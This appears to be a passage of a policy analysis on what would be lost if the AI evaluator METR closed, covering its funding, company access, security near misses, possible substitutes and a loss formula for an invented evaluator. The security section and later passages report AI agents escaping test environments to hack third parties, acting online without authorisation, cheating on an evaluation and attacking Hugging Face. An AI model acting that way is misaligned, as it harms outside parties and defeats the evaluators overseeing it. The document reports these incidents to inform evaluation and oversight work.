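A successor would probably find it easier to get money than people. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* reports that philanthropic funders also raised about $38 million that year for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In late 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million very well in 2026. It then secured commitments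 of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times the combined amount. This comparison exaggerates METR's growth because commitments can cover several years, but donors on this scale could easily fund a successor if they trusted it.

An evaluator without such donors would have to charge fees, which might make it less free to criticise its clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

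Access also depends on good relations with companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Companies can form these relationships quickly under pressure. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on a single day in November.

Deeper work seems to take more preparation. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company and METR began the process behind the study of research acceleration "earlier in the year", well before Anthropic promised in September to host embedded evaluators, as ETV Bharat reported. METR published the study in November and had already worked with Anthropic for years. A newcomer would probably need at least several months to produce anything comparable.

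Finally, a substitute would need tests. METR's published results and its Hawk software would survive its closure, but most of its tasks are private. If it closed without passing them on, someone would have to write new ones and pay skilled people to attempt them while being timed. METR could prevent this cheaply by agreeing now to leave its tasks and timings to Epoch AI or the British institute.

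Material for other kinds of test can be even more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that somebody had asked it for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious software flaws that were not public. To do this responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

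### Keeping attackers out and agents in

An evaluator has to protect the models and secrets that companies share with it. METR's two near misses in 2026 give some idea of what a new organisation would have to learn.

METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was open to the internet behind a login page. The researcher had built the app with an AI coding tool, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to access a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits.

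METR was slow to notice because large bills and strange error messages are normal in its work. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key worked only on public models.

In the second incident, in May, attackers who were apparently looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, using AI agents to search for weaknesses, and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through the website where it publishes records of its tests. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but some sensitive model data had got in. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered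 the flaw or read anything private.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and paid for more outside testing. These changes are sensible, but METR had around 35 people and was already handling unreleased models before it made them. A new evaluator would become a target as soon as it received its first unreleased model, and a team of five or ten may not be able to spare anyone for full-time security work.

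Evaluators also have to stop the models they test from attacking other people. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving another organisation's evaluation environment. Anthropic later blamed a misconfiguration in that environment, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had deliberately let the models run without their usual cyber safeguards, as evaluators often need it to do.

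Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let a Meta model onto the internet, where the model exploited a vulnerability at another company (statement reproduced by the programmer Willison, 2026). Meta has an interest in blaming Irregular, its contractor. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was a different kind of mistake.

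METR said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched its records. METR also does less cybersecurity testing than Irregular or the British institute, so it has had fewer chances to make this mistake. The incidents show that even experienced, well-funded evaluators can fail to contain the agents they test. If METR closed, companies might reasonably hesitate to give its work to an organisation with no track record.

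### Which work would lapse?

METR's services differ a lot in how easily others could take them over. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

| Service | Nearest substitute | What would be missing at first |
|---|---|---|
| Public measures of capability | Epoch AI, data that companies publish | A scale in human working hours |
| Tests before release | AI Security Institute, Apollo | METR's own long tasks |
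| Risk assessment across companies | None ready | The whole service |
| Employee-level work at Anthropic | Apollo or Redwood, if Anthropic agreed | Several months of access and experience |
| Incident investigation | Redwood | Staff and a second team's judgement |

People tracking how fast AI is improving have already had to manage partly without METR's best-known measure, the time-horizon chart, and have used other evidence. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the chart might soon be obsolete, and since May METR has had no reliable figure for the strongest models. The Indian Express reported that METR itself used a version of Epoch's capability index in its study of Anthropic. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff.

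Neither of these fully replaces the chart. Naam's argument is about how far the companies' figures fall short of METR's scale, so he needed METR's work even to criticise it. He also writes that he could use little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not published the kind of detail OpenAI had. Outsiders can run their own tests on any public model, but they must wait for a company to release its internal figures.

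METR also continues to look for better measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evidence from METR's tests of public models. The post has eleven contributors, a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. Epoch would be the most natural organisation to take over this work, since it already has a benchmark with METR and a large grant of its own, but it would need some time to hire the equivalent of those eleven people.

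Other evaluators already do much of the testing before release. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model, with capped usage, and that some now get days for work that used to get weeks. When evaluators share a connection, adding another doesn't necessarily produce more testing, and METR's absence might give the others slightly more access.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a good evaluation can have little effect. According to 金融界, METR gave OpenAI its report on the model's cheating before the release. Sol was still among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A less skilled evaluator might have missed the cheating, but the outcome would probably not have been much worse. The finding was probably more useful after the attack, when it helped outsiders see that the attack fitted a pattern.

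The assessment of four companies at once would be much harder to replace. No other evaluator has published anything like METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which four rivals had to trust one organisation not to pass their secrets to the others. The British institute might be able to do the same kind of assessment because it already works with several developers. But Barnes told 80,000 Hours that working with METR is lower stakes for companies than working with governments, since fewer lawyers and government-relations staff have to approve it. She added that government institutes have political priorities to consider and may not know whether they will exist in a few years.

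However, METR has published only one such report, so it is too early to call this a regular service. If the planned second report never appeared, the public would no longer be able to see whether the risk had grown since March. That would be a serious loss, because the first report's conclusions were already badly out of date by July.

METR was also still the only organization in Anthropic's top tier of access in October, UA.News reported, but that could change. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If Anthropic did this by moving Apollo or Redwood into the top tier, METR would no longer be unique there, even if the quality of its work hadn't declined.

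Apollo could probably do a good deal of METR's work under the terms it has at OpenAI, but it would do less of it in public. Its team of six there is as large as METR's at Anthropic, and it can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Zvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

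AI companies often turn to METR first to investigate incidents. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said in August it planned to work with METR on an independent review after its own incidents. Without METR, Redwood could lead the next investigation, but it would have fewer people to read the evidence.

Courts might uncover things that neither group could. ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, whereas METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it. But lawsuits can take years, and the state's lawyers will look for evidence of liability. They have less reason to study why the agents behaved as they did, which is what a developer most needs to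 know before it trains the next model.

### What if METR had grown more slowly?

Donors' choices usually affect how large METR is rather than whether it exists, and extra money probably makes less difference than METR's achievements suggest. If hiring is the main limit, an organisation with half of that $71 million might have employed nearly as many people by the end of 2026.

The extra money can still help. METR plans to spend it on studying autonomous abilities, AI systems that improve themselves, monitoring, company risk assessments and incidents, according to Business Standard. It can also pay for longer tasks and more security staff, and it lets METR turn down fees from the companies it assesses. Barnes also said more funding would save senior staff time on fundraising and allow higher salaries, though she doubted a slightly higher salary would persuade many people.

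Slower growth would also have left more people free for other work. Critics within AI safety have argued that METR and Apollo attracted more of the field's talent than any organisations except the leading AI companies. One critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. He argued that they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

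METR responds that only two or three of its employees had full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they joined. It says it tracks this when hiring to avoid pulling people away from other good work. Several people on the critic's list had come straight from university or left a PhD, and others had worked in grantmaking or policy.

Much of the disagreement is about which people to count. The critic thinks that people who can start and manage organisations and explain ideas are scarcer than technical researchers, so counting only technical researchers misses most of the loss to safety work. METR's defenders focused on technical staff because most of its jobs are technical. Both sides agree that METR has taken fewer people from safety work than Anthropic has. One participant pointed out that the British institute is much larger than METR.

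The low count of technical researchers seems plausible, since METR has had particular trouble hiring software engineers, most of whom work outside AI safety. But the critic is right that a former grantmaker or policy specialist also had other work to do. Closing METR would do less harm than its output suggests if its staff would otherwise be doing similar safety work elsewhere, and more if they would be building products at technology companies.

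### Putting numbers on the loss

An invented evaluator called Plover has two teams. One examines the internal safeguards of several rival companies, and the other tests whether models can hack into software. Take the value of one year of each team's work as 1. If Plover closes, the expected loss from each team's absence is:

loss = T − pq(T − d)

Here T is the number of years Plover would have continued, p is the chance that a substitute appears, d is the number of years it takes to start, and q is the quality of its work relative to Plover's. The second half of the formula is therefore the expected value of the substitute's work during the remaining years.

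Suppose T is three years. Few organisations could persuade several rival companies to give them access, so the chance of a substitute for the first team is only 80%. The substitute would take a year to start, then work for two years at half the quality, which is equivalent to one year of the first team's work. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives 0.8 years, so the expected loss is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 years of the first team's work.

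Plenty of people can test hacking ability, so there is a 95% chance that a group 90% as good would replace the second team within three months. The substitute's expected value is 0.95 × 0.9 × 2.75, or about 2.35, which leaves a loss of about 0.65. The loss would be more than three times as large for the first team, even if both teams are equally good at their jobs.

For the first team, the quality of the substitute matters most. Raising it from 50% to 90% would cut the loss from 2.2 to 1.56. Having the substitute start in three months instead of a year would cut the loss only to 1.9, and raising the chance of a substitute to 95% would cut it to 2.05. A donor who wanted to make Plover easier to replace should therefore train a capable rival before trying to make it start sooner.

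The next step is to subtract what Plover's staff and money would achieve elsewhere. If each team would otherwise do work worth 0.3 a year, or 0.9 over three years, the net loss from closing the first team falls to 1.3. For the second team the net loss is −0.25, so closing it would be a slight improvement, even though it does good work and its replacement is a little worse.

An estimate like this can easily count the same people twice. If the substitute is good because it hired Plover's staff, those staff can't also be doing something useful elsewhere. The substitute may also have to drop other work. Suppose the group that takes over the hacking tests gives up a project worth 0.4 a year. The expected loss from that is 0.95 × 2.75 × 0.4, or about 1.05, which raises the total loss from 0.65 to about 1.7 before subtracting anything for the freed staff. Because the field is so short of people,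 even a replacement that seems to lose very little may displace a lot of valuable work.

Nobody has good figures for METR. Its public measures and pre-release tests probably resemble Plover's second team, while its assessment of four companies and its work inside Anthropic are closer to the first. The loss of other work is likely to matter in every case, because Redwood, Apollo and Epoch would have to take people off their own projects unless they could hire METR's staff.

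The formula also gives every year equal value. METR saw a significant risk that AI research at Anthropic would speed up further over the next 12 months. If it does, a substitute that takes a year to start could miss the period when an outside view was most useful, and the loss would be much larger than a calculation over three equal years suggests.
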